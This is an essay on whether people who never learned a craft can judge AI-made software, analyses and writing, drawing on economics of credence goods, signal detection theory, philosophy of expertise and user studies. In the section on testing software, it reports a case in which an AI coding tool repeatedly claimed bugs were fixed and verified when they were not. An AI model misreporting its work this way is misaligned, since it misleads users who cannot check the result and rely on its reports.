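# Can people who never learned a craft judge AI work done in it?

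## What is being asked, and how is good judgement measured?

AI systems now make software, data analyses, texts and designs for people who describe what they want in ordinary language. Many of these people never learned the craft involved, yet they must decide whether work they could not have made themselves is good enough to use. For example, a hair salon owner who cannot program asks an AI system for a web page where customers can book appointments. The owner books a haircut, sees it appear in the calendar, cancels it and tries again from a phone. Each step works. The owner must now decide whether to send the page's address to several hundred customers, who will enter their names and telephone numbers.

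The salon is invented, but people are already in that position. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders*, reported that people with no programming background were using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to book theatre tickets, file taxes and monitor tomato plants. How soon they would notice a mistake depends on the task. Someone with the wrong ticket finds out at the theatre door, but an error in a tax return can go unnoticed for years.

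### Stating the goal and checking the result

The salon owner has two jobs. The first, intent-setting, is saying what the work should achieve and what counts as done, while the AI decides how to do it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code make about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. The second job, verification, is finding out whether the finished work is correct and fit for its purpose. Verification is easier with a specification, an exact statement of what the work must do. The owner wrote only one sentence, which doesn't specify what should happen when two customers pick the same half hour at the same moment. The AI decided that, and the owner may not know that a decision was needed.

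Andrej Karpathy, an experienced programmer, coined the term "vibe coding" for one way of working like this in a post on X in February 2025. He described telling the AI what he wanted, accepting every change without reading it and pasting error messages back in without comment. If that didn't fix a bug, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. The idea was to "forget that the code even exists", and he thought the approach "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects".

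People soon applied the term "vibe coding" to nearly all programming with AI. Willison (2025) objected in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)* and reserved the term for building software without reviewing the code. In his view, someone who reviews the AI's code, tests it thoroughly and can explain it to another person is simply developing software. *Vibe Coding* (2026), an entry on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, draws the same distinction and uses "agentic programming" for the work of programmers who let AI write all their code but still care what is in it. In this narrower sense, vibe coding means making software by prompting an AI and judging the result mainly by running it. Unlike Karpathy, who chose not to read the code, the salon owner is unable to.

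In *Vibe Coding in Practice*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2025) gathered 518 accounts of vibe coding from 101 blog posts, forum threads and articles. Many of the people in these accounts skipped testing, used the AI's output unchanged or asked the AI to do the checking. The review can't be used to estimate how common these habits are, because they left out accounts by experienced developers who checked their work critically. Their definition of vibe coding also covers both professionals in a hurry and people who cannot program, and these groups differ a good deal in what they could check if they tried.

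An untrained judge is someone who has never learned to do the kind of work being judged. A beginner has some training in the craft but little practice. A practitioner does the work competently, usually for a living. These labels are relative to the craft, so a surgeon is a practitioner of surgery but an untrained judge of a booking page. Most experiments on judging AI work recruited students or working developers, so their results apply to untrained judges like the salon owner only by inference.

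An untrained judge may still have plenty of domain knowledge, meaning knowledge of the problem the work should solve. The salon owner knows that a colouring takes two hours and a trim takes thirty minutes, and will notice if the page gives both the same slot. Anthropic's researchers rated users on something close to this knowledge. On their scale, an accountant who has never programmed in Python but tells the AI exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce counts as an expert at that task. A "novice" in their data has a weak grasp of the task, whether or not they can program.

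### What looking and using can reveal

Economists sort goods by how buyers learn about their quality. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which buyers can assess by inspecting them before they pay, from experience goods, which they can assess only by using them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of the first and wine as an example of the second. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality a buyer may be unable to judge even after use. Car repairs and medical treatment are the standard examples, and Dulleck and colleagues also list the provision of software.

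A single product can have qualities of every sort. Wilde (1976), in *On the formal theory of inspection and evaluation in product markets*, modelled goods as bundles of characteristics, some observable by inspection and others only by consumption. That model fits AI-made work better than any single label does. The examples in this table are invented.

| AI-made work | Visible by looking | Learned by using | Often unknown even after use |
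|---|---|---|---|
| Code: a booking page | Whether it shows the opening hours | Whether a booking reaches the calendar | Whether a stranger can read the customers' details |
| Writing: a leaflet on a medicine | Whether it fits on one page | Whether patients can follow the instructions | Whether a side effect is missing from the list |
| Design: an online order form | Whether the colours match the brand | Whether customers complete it | Whether those who gave up would have finished a different form |
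| Analysis: a report on sales | Whether the chart covers all twelve months | Whether its forecast for next month comes true | Whether the price cut caused the rise in sales |

Economists use "credence" in two senses, and both apply to AI work. In the sense Dulleck and colleagues adopt, buyers can feel the benefit of what they got but do not know what they needed. A driver whose car runs again cannot tell whether the garage replaced more parts than necessary, and a shop manager who receives a sales report may not know that the question needed a different method. In the other sense, buyers know what they want but cannot observe whether they got it, as with organic food. The salon owner knows that telephone numbers should stay private but cannot see whether they do.

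Which column a quality belongs in depends on who is judging it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) observe in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that a customer able to make the diagnosis might face no credence problem. They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. This gap is what one would expect if knowledge protects the buyer, but it is only suggestive, because doctors' families may differ from other patients in health as well as in knowledge. A programmer who reads the booking page's code can move some of its privacy problems from the last column to the first.

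A hidden fault is a defect that neither looking at the work nor using it normally reveals. People who cannot observe a quality directly often judge it by a stand-in sign that is easy to see, such as a program running or a text reading smoothly. Smoothness predicts accuracy if the people who write smoothly are mostly the people who also check their facts. The sign loses its value once a maker can produce smooth text without checking the facts.

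Repeated buying does not necessarily solve the problem. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) models buyers who learn an AI system's quality by using it, but in a market so large that this tells them little about their next purchase. In a laboratory market for credence goods with 936 participants, Dulleck and colleagues found that letting buyers recognise sellers who had served them before did little for the market's efficiency, whereas requiring sellers to provide sufficient quality had a crucial effect. Those sellers could profit by cheating, while an AI system may simply be wrong, but this difference does not help a buyer who cannot tell that the work is bad.

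### Three yardsticks

To find out how well people judge, a researcher needs some independent way of establishing whether the work was any good.

The most exact way to measure judgement is to use work whose faults the researcher already knows, either because specialists have confirmed them or because the researcher put them there. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) describe a test of the second kind in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, which their institute is developing as a commercial product. A program inserts errors into an AI-written draft, and the candidate checks it. When asked to state the falsehood itself, the AI refused in all five runs. The inserted errors are statements that the source does not support and omissions of relevant content, both of which are common in machine-written summaries. But a planted error may be easier or harder to spot than the ones an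 AI makes unprompted. The list of known faults may also be incomplete, in which case a judge who flags a real but unlisted fault is marked as raising a false alarm.

For much writing and design, nobody can draw up a list of faults, so researchers compare untrained judges with practitioners instead. This works only to the extent that practitioners agree with one another. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes a 1949 address to the Radiological Society of North America, in which the society's president noted that different radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. They differed partly because some needed less evidence than others before reporting disease. With writing, it is also unclear whose judgement should count. If an ordinary reader disagrees with an editor about a leaflet meant for ordinary readers, it is not obvious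 that the reader is wrong.

Researchers can also check judgements against later outcomes, such as whether the software failed or the forecast came true. These outcomes are closest to what people care about, but they arrive slowly and mix judgement with luck, since an insecure page that nobody attacks has the same history as a secure one. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's repair customer can observe only whether the problem still exists, so a customer whose problem is gone still does not know whether the garage did the right work or too much. Researchers often cannot see outcomes at all. Anthropic had to work from transcripts, where the evidence for a "verified success" could be a passing test, saved code or the user's own statement that the result was what they wanted. Using the user's statement to test whether users can judge the work is circular.

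### Hits, false alarms and d′

Once there is a standard for which items are faulty, two numbers describe a judge's decisions. The hit rate is the share of faulty items that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the judge flags. Suppose an AI produces 100 pieces of work, 20 of them faulty. The hit rate is then the share of those 20 that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the other 80 that the judge flags.

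| | No judge | Untrained judge | Practitioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | – | 30% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | – | 20% | 10% |
| Faulty items flagged, of 20 | 0 | 6 | 16 |
| Sound items flagged, of 80 | 0 | 16 | 8 |
| Items approved | 100 | 78 | 76 |
| Share of approved items that are sound | 80% | 82% | 95% |
| d′ | – | 0.3 | 2.1 |

The two judges reject about the same number of items, 22 for the untrained judge and 24 for the practitioner. But the practitioner lets 4 faulty items through, while the untrained judge lets through 14. The untrained judge raises the share of sound work only from 80% to 82%, and rejects 16 good pieces in doing so.

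The hit rate alone would mislead here. Suppose the untrained judge grows more suspicious, without getting any better at telling good from bad, and now flags 60% of the faulty items. Their hit rate doubles, but their false-alarm rate also climbs to about 47%, and only 50 items survive, 84% of them sound. Peh and colleagues therefore want tests to include true but surprising statements alongside the errors, because a test that counts only hits rewards people for suspecting everything.

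Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception, separates the ability to tell items apart from the readiness to flag them. On this theory each item leaves the judge with an impression of how faulty it seems, and the judge flags any item whose impression passes some threshold. Faulty items seem worse on average, but the two groups overlap. The measure d′ (say "d-prime") is the distance between the two averages, in units of the spread within each group:

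d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. The untrained judge's d′ is −0.52 − (−0.84), or about 0.3, and the practitioner's is 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.1. A d′ of 0 means no ability to tell faulty work from sound. If each judge saw one faulty and one sound item side by side, the untrained judge would pick out the faulty one about 59% of the time and the practitioner about 93%, compared with 50% by guessing. These figures assume that each judge's impressions of faulty and sound work follow normal curves of equal spread. Stanislaw and Todorov caution that a plain flag-or-approve task cannot test that assumption.

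How strict a judge should be is a separate question, which depends on how common faults are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If missing a fault does *k* times as much harm as rejecting a sound item, then approving the whole invented batch unseen does 20*k* units of harm, rejecting all of it does 80, and the untrained judge's mistakes do 14*k* + 16. The untrained judge therefore does better than both of these policies only if *k* is between about 2.7 and 4.6. The practitioner, whose mistakes do 4*k* + 8 units of harm, does better than both if *k* is between 0.5 and 18. An untrained judge who flags items at these rates would do less harm by approving everything when *k* is below about 2.7, and by rejecting everything when it is above about 4.6.

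A study that trained intelligence analysts to recognise AI-generated images illustrates a change in d′. The training session contained 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones, so it might have merely taught the analysts to answer "AI" more often. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that d′ rose by 0.36, while the shift towards answering "AI" was small and not statistically significant. So the analysts had mostly become better at telling the images apart. The gain in d′ is about as large as the untrained judge's entire d′ in the invented batch.

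None of these figures measures how confident the judge is. Calibration is how closely a judge's confidence matches how often the judge is right, and a judge can be well calibrated without being skilled. Someone who approves the whole invented batch and gives each item an 80% chance of being sound is perfectly calibrated but filters out nothing. But confidence affects what people do next. A salon owner who realises that a working page proves little about privacy can pay a programmer to check it, which the owner would have no reason to do if they felt certain.

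## Does judging a craft require being able to practise it?

Plato and Aristotle answered this question differently. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks how anyone could tell a real doctor from a pretender. He imagines a person who understands knowledge in general but has never learned medicine. That person might recognise that the doctor knows something, but to find out whether it is medicine, they would have to look at cases of health and disease and judge whether the doctor's statements are true and the doctor's actions right. Socrates and Critias, his partner in the conversation, agree that only a doctor could judge either. A craftsman can therefore recognise only a "fellow-artist", in W. R. M. Lamb's 1927 translation. This matters because people who could recognise competence in every field would hand each task to someone able to do it and, Socrates suggests, live without error.

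In his *Politics* (book III, chapter 11), Aristotle asks whether ordinary citizens should elect officials and hold them to account. He considers the objection that only doctors should judge a doctor's work, though he says an educated person who has only studied medicine can judge it too. He then argues that makers are not always the best judges. The person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder does, a pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter, and a guest judges a feast better than the cook.

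The two arguments concern different qualities. Socrates asks whether a treatment was right, which depends on facts about disease that a patient cannot see. Aristotle asks whether a thing suits its users, who have evidence about this that the maker lacks. A house has qualities of both kinds. Its occupant knows that the kitchen is dark but may not notice for years that a beam is too thin for its load. Aristotle's judges also understand the work the thing is used for. His pilot cannot carve a rudder but understands steering, just as the salon owner cannot program but knows how long a colouring takes.

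### Judging the maker, or learning the language

Someone who cannot assess a piece of work can try to assess whoever made it. The alternative is to settle the disputed issue oneself, which *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) calls "extremely unpromising" because training gives experts such an advantage. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, starts from Socrates' doctor and asks how a layperson could reasonably trust one expert over another when the two disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, assessments of the two by qualified people (including diplomas), their interests and biases, and their track records.

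Experts' arguments are of limited help to a layperson, who cannot find out whether many of their premises are true. Goldman calls such premises esoteric. But if one expert answers every point and the other never manages a reply, the layperson has some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman is warier of treating quick, smooth delivery as a sign of expertise, because a well-coached witness can also produce it.

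Counting how many experts agree can also mislead. Goldman argues that a guru's hundred obedient followers add nothing to the guru's opinion, because they would have repeated it whether or not it was true. Coady (2023), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that such counting is often a bad idea but rejects the general principle that opinions which depend on one another add no weight.

Besides judging the maker or becoming one, a person can learn the language that practitioners speak among themselves. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, call fluency in this language "interactional expertise". People can acquire it through long immersion in practitioners' talk, without doing the work. Collins and Evans argue that the resulting understanding can be as good as a practitioner's for making technical judgements.

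Their best example is Collins himself, a sociologist who began a long study of gravitational-wave physicists in the mid-1990s. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to detect gravitational waves with instruments four kilometres long. Barish reasoned that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to the necessary level, so the big instrument needed only its extra length. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a technique the big instrument would need to get enough light. It had not, so Collins asked whether the new arrangement could introduce new noise. Barish agreed that it could, though he thought such noise would take hard work to remove and was not a fundamental obstacle. Collins had found a gap in the director's argument even though he could not have built either instrument.

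After nearly a decade in the field, Collins also passed an "imitation game", in which judges compare written answers from a real practitioner and from someone posing as one. The organisers barred mathematical questions and edited out stylistic clues, so the game tested how well he could talk about the subject, not whether he could check a calculation. When he later tried to work out some principles of data analysis on his own, he ended up in another heated argument with the physicists, and he and Evans now call the attempt futile. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) describes a similar test in which judges could not tell colour-blind people from people with normal sight by questioning them about colour, though someone who talks faultlessly about red and green may still miss that a chart uses both.

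Few customers will spend ten years among programmers. Collins and Evans warn that a clear account of a science makes readers feel they understand it when they do not. An AI system's clear account of its own code could easily have the same effect.

### Makers and non-makers compared

Psychologists compared makers with non-makers well before generative AI. In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (2008), Kaufman, Baer and colleagues gave 205 students ten minutes each to write a very short science-fiction poem modelled on the haiku. Ten published poets and 106 other students then rated the poems for creativity on a scale from 1 to 6, working alone and without a scoring guide. The poets were stricter, averaging 3.09 against the students' 4.47. They also preferred different poems. The correlation between the two groups' ratings was only about 0.21,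 where 0 means the ratings were unrelated and 1 means they rose and fell together perfectly.

The students also agreed less with one another. For panels of ten, the reliability of the average rating (its consistency, with a maximum of 1) was 0.80 among the poets and 0.58 among the students. Aristotle thought that many people together judge music and poetry better than one man, because each understands a different part. A larger group should also smooth out individual quirks, and the average rating of the whole student group had a reliability of 0.94. But if the students had simply been noisier judges by the poets' standard, the two groups' averages would have correlated at about 0.88, given how reliable they were. The students seem to have shared a different standard, and adding more of them would mainly have measured that standard more precisely.

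No independent fact settles whether the students were wrong. Kaufman and colleagues compare the students' ratings to publicly voted film awards, which often go to different films from the Academy Awards. Someone who wants to know what audiences enjoy should perhaps ask them. The gap between experts and non-experts may also depend on which quality they judge. In a 1996 study of student art that Kaufman and colleagues cite, experts' scores correlated with those of interested non-experts for originality, but not for craftsmanship or quality.

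Untrained and expert ratings of student short stories have correlated at 0.71, so very short poems may be an extreme case. Some experience also seems to help. Kaufman and colleagues mention an earlier study in which gifted high-school students with a strong interest in writing agreed well with one another and significantly with experts. A later review, *Beyond New and Appropriate* (Kaufman and Baer, 2012), suggests that such "quasi-experts" may be an acceptable compromise when experts are hard to find.

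Poets have usually read and written more poetry than students, so these studies cannot show which of the two matters. Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues (2008), in *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players*, came closer to separating practice from exposure. They showed film clips of free shots to ten elite players, ten "expert watchers" (five coaches and five sports journalists) and ten novices. The watchers did not play but had seen about as much basketball as the players. Each clip stopped at one of ten points, from early in the throw until the ball was close to the basket, and the viewer answered "in", "out" or "I don't know". Half of the shots went in. The last two columns below were calculated from the published averages.

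| | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Correct when they gave a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 66.7% | 3.8% | 29.5% | 95% |
| Coaches and journalists | 43.8% | 16.9% | 39.3% | 72% |
| Novices | 40.4% | 10.2% | 49.4% | 80% |

Despite their years of watching, the coaches and journalists gave about as many correct answers as the novices. They also gave more wrong ones, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance. The players did better than both groups even on clips that ended before the ball left the thrower's hand, which suggests that they were using cues from the thrower's body. Once the ball was very close to the basket, the coaches, journalists and novices made almost no errors.

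Collins and Evans include non-playing coaches and high-level journalists among their examples of interactional experts. The basketball result does not refute their claim, which concerns judgements that people can put into words, because these viewers had only a fraction of a second to read a movement. The groups were also small, and elite players may have had unusually sharp perception before they trained. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that someone who has seen a great deal of a craft can judge it as a practitioner would.

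Code is closer to what AI systems produce. In *Relationships between reading, tracing and writing skills in introductory programming*, Lopez, Whalley and colleagues (2008) analysed the exam papers of 38 students who had just finished their first semester of Java programming. These students had some training, unlike people who never learned to code. On average, they earned 48% of the marks for tracing loops (working out by hand what a repeating piece of code would return), 40% for explaining in plain English what some code does, and 37% for writing code.

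So reading code was not much easier for the students than writing it, although the percentages also depend on how hard each question was. One of their worst results was on a question about a program that ran but sometimes stopped with an error. They had to explain why, and they averaged 25% on the question as a whole. Unlike a customer trying out a booking page, they at least knew that something was wrong.

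Students who read code well also tended to write it well. Marks for tracing loops and explaining code together accounted for 46% of the variation in marks for writing. Lopez and colleagues suggested that the skills might form a hierarchy, with reading below writing. Their sample of 38 was too small to support this strongly, which was one reason Fowler, Smith and colleagues ran a replication, reported in *Reevaluating the relationship between explaining, tracing, and writing skills in CS1* (2022). In *Surely We Must Learn to Read before We Learn to Write!*, Simon, Lopez and colleagues had noticed weaker students apparently writing code better than they could read it, but a second set of exam results did not show this, and statistical tests did not support it. The skills are related, but it is unclear whether one must come before the other.

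### Is checking easier than making?

Many people believe that checking work is easier than producing it. Kaufman and colleagues quote the psychologist David Perkins, who wrote in 1981 that for most people "critical abilities are more advanced than productive abilities". For example, someone who can't bake can still tell that a cake is burnt. But the students who struggled to explain short pieces of Java fit this claim less well.

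Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, an essay on university mathematics and generative AI, argues that it depends on whether a short, decisive check exists. Osano calls such checks bounded. Suppose an AI reports that *x* = 3 solves the equation

x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 0

Someone who doesn't know how to solve a cubic equation can still check that *x* = 3 is a solution of *x*³ − 6*x*² + 11*x* − 6 = 0. Putting 3 in place of *x* gives 27 − 54 + 33 − 6, which is 0. Checking the answer takes much less skill than finding it.

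Substituting a number into the equation shows only whether that number is a solution, though. The numbers 1 and 2 also solve this equation, and the arithmetic above would not reveal them to someone who needed every solution. The check also doesn't show that this was the right equation for the problem. Osano gives the example of choosing between a model in which growth keeps accelerating (exponential) and one in which it levels off (logistic), which substitution cannot decide. It also cannot decide whether a step in a proof is valid or merely plausible. Osano cites a 2003 study by Selden and Selden in which undergraduates asked to judge purported proofs relied on surface features such as format and symbols. A computer can check every step of a proof in a suitable formal language, but someone still has to check that it proves the intended theorem.

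Osano maintains that an open-ended check requires essentially the competence to do the work, and often more, because a plausible mistake is harder to catch than to avoid. This seems too strong as a general rule. Collins could not have designed LIGO, but he found a gap in its director's reasoning. One serious fault is enough to reject a piece of work, and an outsider may happen to recognise it. To approve the work, a judge must be reasonably sure that it has no serious faults, including kinds the judge has never heard of. Untrained judges can therefore often show that work is bad, but they will find it much harder to show that it is good.

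Even a limited check is useless to someone who doesn't think of it. With two phones, the salon owner could find out in a minute whether the booking page accepts two customers for the same half hour. But the owner would have to think of that problem, whereas a programmer who had built a few booking systems would probably test for it first.

### Do poor judges know that they are poor?

People who know the limits of their judgement can ask for help. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning argued that the least competent people often don't know their limits. They tested Cornell University students on logic, grammar and humour, scoring the humour test by comparing the students' ratings of jokes with those of professional comedians. Across the tests, students in the bottom quarter scored on average at the 12th percentile but put themselves at the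 62nd.

Kruger and Dunning argued that in a subject like grammar, people need the same knowledge to recognise a right answer as to give one, so those who lack it are poorly placed to notice that they do. To test this, they brought back the best and worst performers on the grammar test and had them grade other students' answers. The worst performers graded less accurately, and they did not lower their opinion of their own work after seeing better work. In another experiment, a short training in logic made weak students more realistic about how badly they had done.

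Critics object that much of the Dunning-Kruger pattern would appear even if strong and weak students had equally poor insight into their own ability. The bottom quarter of any group averages about the 12th percentile by definition, and the top quarter about the 88th. If every student guessed "62nd", the bottom quarter would overrate themselves by about 50 points and the top quarter would underrate themselves by about 26, even though none of them had any insight into their own ability. Real guesses do rise somewhat with ability, but a weak relationship combined with a general tendency to feel above average produces much the same pattern.

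Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski tested the objection in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact* (2020). They compared 929 people's estimates of their own intelligence with their scores on a reasoning test. If low scorers were especially bad at judging themselves, their estimates should have been more scattered than other people's, and the line relating estimates to scores should have curved. Gignac and Zajenkowski found neither, though the usual Dunning-Kruger pattern appeared when they sorted the same people into groups by score.

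Their result undermines one explanation of the errors, but people with low scores still overrate themselves on average, and confidence is still a poor guide to ability. Osano cites research showing a similarly weak link between how well students think they have understood technical material and how well they actually have. For some skills, low performers may also be worse at telling whether their answers are correct. In 2021 Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths published much larger repeats of the grammar and logic studies, and their analysis favoured this view. The objection to that explanation applies at most partly to Kruger and Dunning's grading experiment, because the experiment measured how accurately students marked other people's work.

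People who know nothing about a craft don't necessarily think they have mastered it. Kruger and Dunning noted that most people know they cannot rebuild a car engine, and the basketball novices answered "I don't know" about half the time. The salon owner also knows they cannot write a booking page, but they have just watched one take a booking, which can easily feel like enough to judge it by.

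## Can people who cannot program tell whether AI-made software and analyses give right results?

The most direct test is Virk and Liu's *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), which asked ten people to find the flaws in eight data analyses made by Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta. All ten worked in marketing, sales or business development and used marketing data at least monthly, but none had professional experience of programming or data science.

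The analyses covered 27 weeks of sales and marketing figures for an imaginary TV company. For each task the AI wrote code, revised it until it ran without errors, and then explained its methods and results in plain English. Participants saw only the explanation. Virk and Liu corrected it wherever it did not match the code, so that nobody would miss a flaw because the AI had misdescribed its work. The AI made all the flaws itself, and the researchers listed the ones that they or the participants found.

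A highlighted note on each task warned participants that the AI often makes mistakes, some of them hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words before criticising it, and the three best performers would earn $6 on top of the basic $8. Even so, participants did not catch any flaw consistently. Many of the flaws were noticed by only one person, and nobody noticed some that could have led to a bad business decision.

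Every analysis contained at least one flaw, so the study gives no false-alarm rate or d′. Some of the criticisms were still mistaken. For example, a real estate manager thought the AI should have used more of the data to test its model than to build it, the reverse of normal practice.

### One price out of many

One task was to calculate how much sales would rise above average if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200. The AI tried only $1,000.

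Suppose, with invented figures, that the company sells $1.25 million worth of televisions in an average week, and that the AI's model predicts $1.35 million at a price of $1,000. The explanation then reports a rise of 8%. That looks like a complete answer, since it names a price within the range and the gain to expect from it. A reader who asked about the other prices might get this:

| Price | Predicted weekly sales | Compared with an average week |
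|---|---|---|
| $800 | $1.30 million | +4% |
| $900 | $1.42 million | +14% |
| $1,000 | $1.35 million | +8% |
| $1,100 | $1.22 million | −2% |
| $1,200 | $1.05 million | −16% |

The best of these prices is $900, and the rise is 14%. People can notice the problem without knowing statistics if they realize that trying only one price can't show which price in a range is best. Five of the ten participants noticed it.

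A reader who got that far would still have to decide whether the model's predictions were any good. The AI reported a mean squared error, the average of the squared prediction errors, of about 133,936,095. Its square root, about 11,600, is roughly the size of a typical error. That would be terrible if the company usually sold 20,000 a week, but very good if it sold 2 million. The AI had also tested the model on only a fifth of the 27 weeks, or five or six weeks. A marketing associate saw no "obvious deficiencies" in this analysis. A chief marketing officer complained that "we're just supposed to trust the results", a fair objection that required no training in statistics.

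Participants noticed wrong steps more often than missing ones. Nobody named the variables the AI should have added when it prepared the data. Most also missed that the AI had ignored seasonal effects when it explained sudden peaks in sales. Marketing staff know about holiday shopping, but they did not think to apply that knowledge to an unfamiliar kind of document.

One item on the researchers' list is debatable. In another task, the AI looked for the best marketing plan but kept each factor, such as advertising spending, within its past range. Virk and Liu count this limit as a flaw because a company can spend more than it ever has, and all ten participants missed it. A statistician might defend the limit, since a model's predictions are least reliable outside the range of its data.

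Virk and Liu then ran a second survey with 18 new participants. They split the AI's method into separate steps and, for half of the tasks, also showed two alternatives to each step. Eight of the nine people who saw only the steps noticed that the AI had tried just one price, compared with four of the nine who also saw alternatives. If the alternatives made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight. On four other tasks, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws. Clear steps may therefore help people notice a simple flaw, but the groups were too small to support firm conclusions.

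Llama-3.1-70B is also far weaker than current models, which would probably make fewer of these mistakes. People would then have fewer errors to catch, but they would be no better at catching the rest. A fairer criticism is that the participants could not open the spreadsheet, draw a chart or ask the AI what would happen at $900.

### Checking an analysis against its data

Professional analysts do use the data when they can. *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2023) opens with an invented analyst who wants to know how many different products customers bought in November and then returned. He asks the AI how many "items" they returned, and it answers 5. He reads the explanation, skims the code and accepts the answer, but the right answer is 2. Customers had returned five units of two products (say, three kettles and two lamps), and the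 AI had counted the units.

The AI's arithmetic was correct, but the analyst's question had two meanings, and the AI used the one he did not intend. He could have found the mistake without programming by looking at the two rows of returned orders, but he would have needed a reason to look at them.

Gu and colleagues watched 22 professional analysts check AI-generated analyses. The analysts had the code, a plain-language explanation, charts, and tables of the data at each stage. They often began by working out what the AI had done. When something seemed wrong, they turned to the data and asked whether the results made sense. The study was qualitative and did not measure how often they caught errors. But its findings suggest that Virk and Liu's participants lacked some of the evidence that practitioners rely on.

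AI systems still make mistakes like the one about returned items. *MUSE* (2026) tested AI agents on data-science tasks and found that their most common recurring mistake, accounting for 56% of the total, was to assume something about how a dataset was organised without checking it. Another 16% came from failing to look for missing data. People who know where a dataset came from are well placed to notice both kinds of mistake, even if they cannot read the code.

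In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026) observed ten biologists and medical researchers using Claude Science, Anthropic's tool for scientific analysis, on their own images of tissue. Most were comfortable with code, but two gave themselves the lowest possible score for it. One of these two said they could not have done the analysis without the AI. Yet when it showed them the boundaries it had drawn between cells, they knew they would have to compare these with other biological markers before judging them.

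Domain knowledge can also lead people to explain away a real fault. Another participant, who was fairly comfortable with code, saw that the AI had flagged some unusually large cells. "Okay, these are just big cells," the participant said, and attributed their size to the type of tissue. In fact, the AI had chosen an unsuitable method for finding the cell boundaries. Hugie and colleagues did not assess whether the finished analyses were biologically correct, so their study cannot show how often the scientists judged well.

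An analysis can also mislead without containing a clear mistake. Analysts must choose which cases to leave out, which other factors to adjust for and which model to use, and several choices may be reasonable. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents with opposing personas analysed the same datasets and reached different results. GPT-5.4, used as an AI reviewer, and people with PhD-level training in statistics checked the analyses for errors serious enough to make a result untrustworthy. They found none in most analyses, and the AI reviewer passed analyses from the opposing personas at similar rates.

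Neither a manager nor a statistician who receives one of these analyses can see the others, but the statistician would know to ask how much the answer changes under different assumptions.

### Finding faults by using the software

An untrained judge can try more things with software. In *FlowCheck*, Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026) had three AI systems (Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and a commercial service called Lovable) each build four web applications and change them over several rounds. They wrote down beforehand what each application should do, then checked whether it did, and found 23 distinct failures in applications that appeared to work.

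They illustrate the problem with a shop that offers a promotional code. Suppose a customer has $50 of goods in the basket and enters a code for 20% off. The page shows "Discount applied!", but the total is still $50 because the program calculated the new price of $40 without displaying or saving it. Anyone who looks at the total will see the fault, but a person who only wants to know whether the button works may read the message and move on.

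Other failures appear only after a particular sequence of actions. All three systems built photo galleries that stored a user's favourites by their position on the page, so different photos could be marked as favourites after a reload. All three also built a task board with a rule against moving a task straight from "not started" to "finished". The rule disappeared when the researchers later asked for a different layout. Someone who had tested the rule at the start would have had to test it again after this seemingly unrelated request.

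Many of these checks need no programming, but the people who thought of them were researchers. *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026), a case study, comes closer to showing what an untrained person can do. Cristina Mancas, based at a school in Bucharest, wrote most of the prompts in Romanian for a database of school trips. Christian Mancas, a university computer scientist, added technical requirements. Google AI Studio, running a Gemini 3.8 model, built the software.

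They found more than twenty bugs by using the first version. The form accepted pupils with birth dates in the future, and in one financial table the headings sat one column to the left of their data. They sent the AI a list, and it replied that everything was "fully implemented, verified and successfully compiled". When they tested again, the form now accepted a birth date in the year 1, several reports still lacked subtotals, and Microsoft Access could not open the backup files. The AI again reported that it had completed and verified every correction, but they found that it had not.

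The backup files show how a fault can go unnoticed in ordinary use. The software produced files with the right extension, which is all that most people would check. Users would learn that the files were useless only by trying to open them, and most people don't open a backup until they have lost the original.

Mancas and Mancas conclude that even non-developers can end up with a "bug-free" application. Their evidence supports only the weaker claim that persistent users can remove many of the faults they can see. It does not rule out other faults. For example, using the forms would not reveal whether a stranger could read the pupils' records. One of the two testers was also a database specialist. Anybody could see that the headings were in the wrong place, but it took training to trace this to a mismatch between two database queries.

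### What people say about their own checking

Most people at least know that AI makes mistakes. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. About 75% of those who answered a question about checking said they checked AI output for mistakes at least some of the time. Some compared the AI's answer with other sources online. That can work for a fact, but a program made to order has no published right answer to compare it with.

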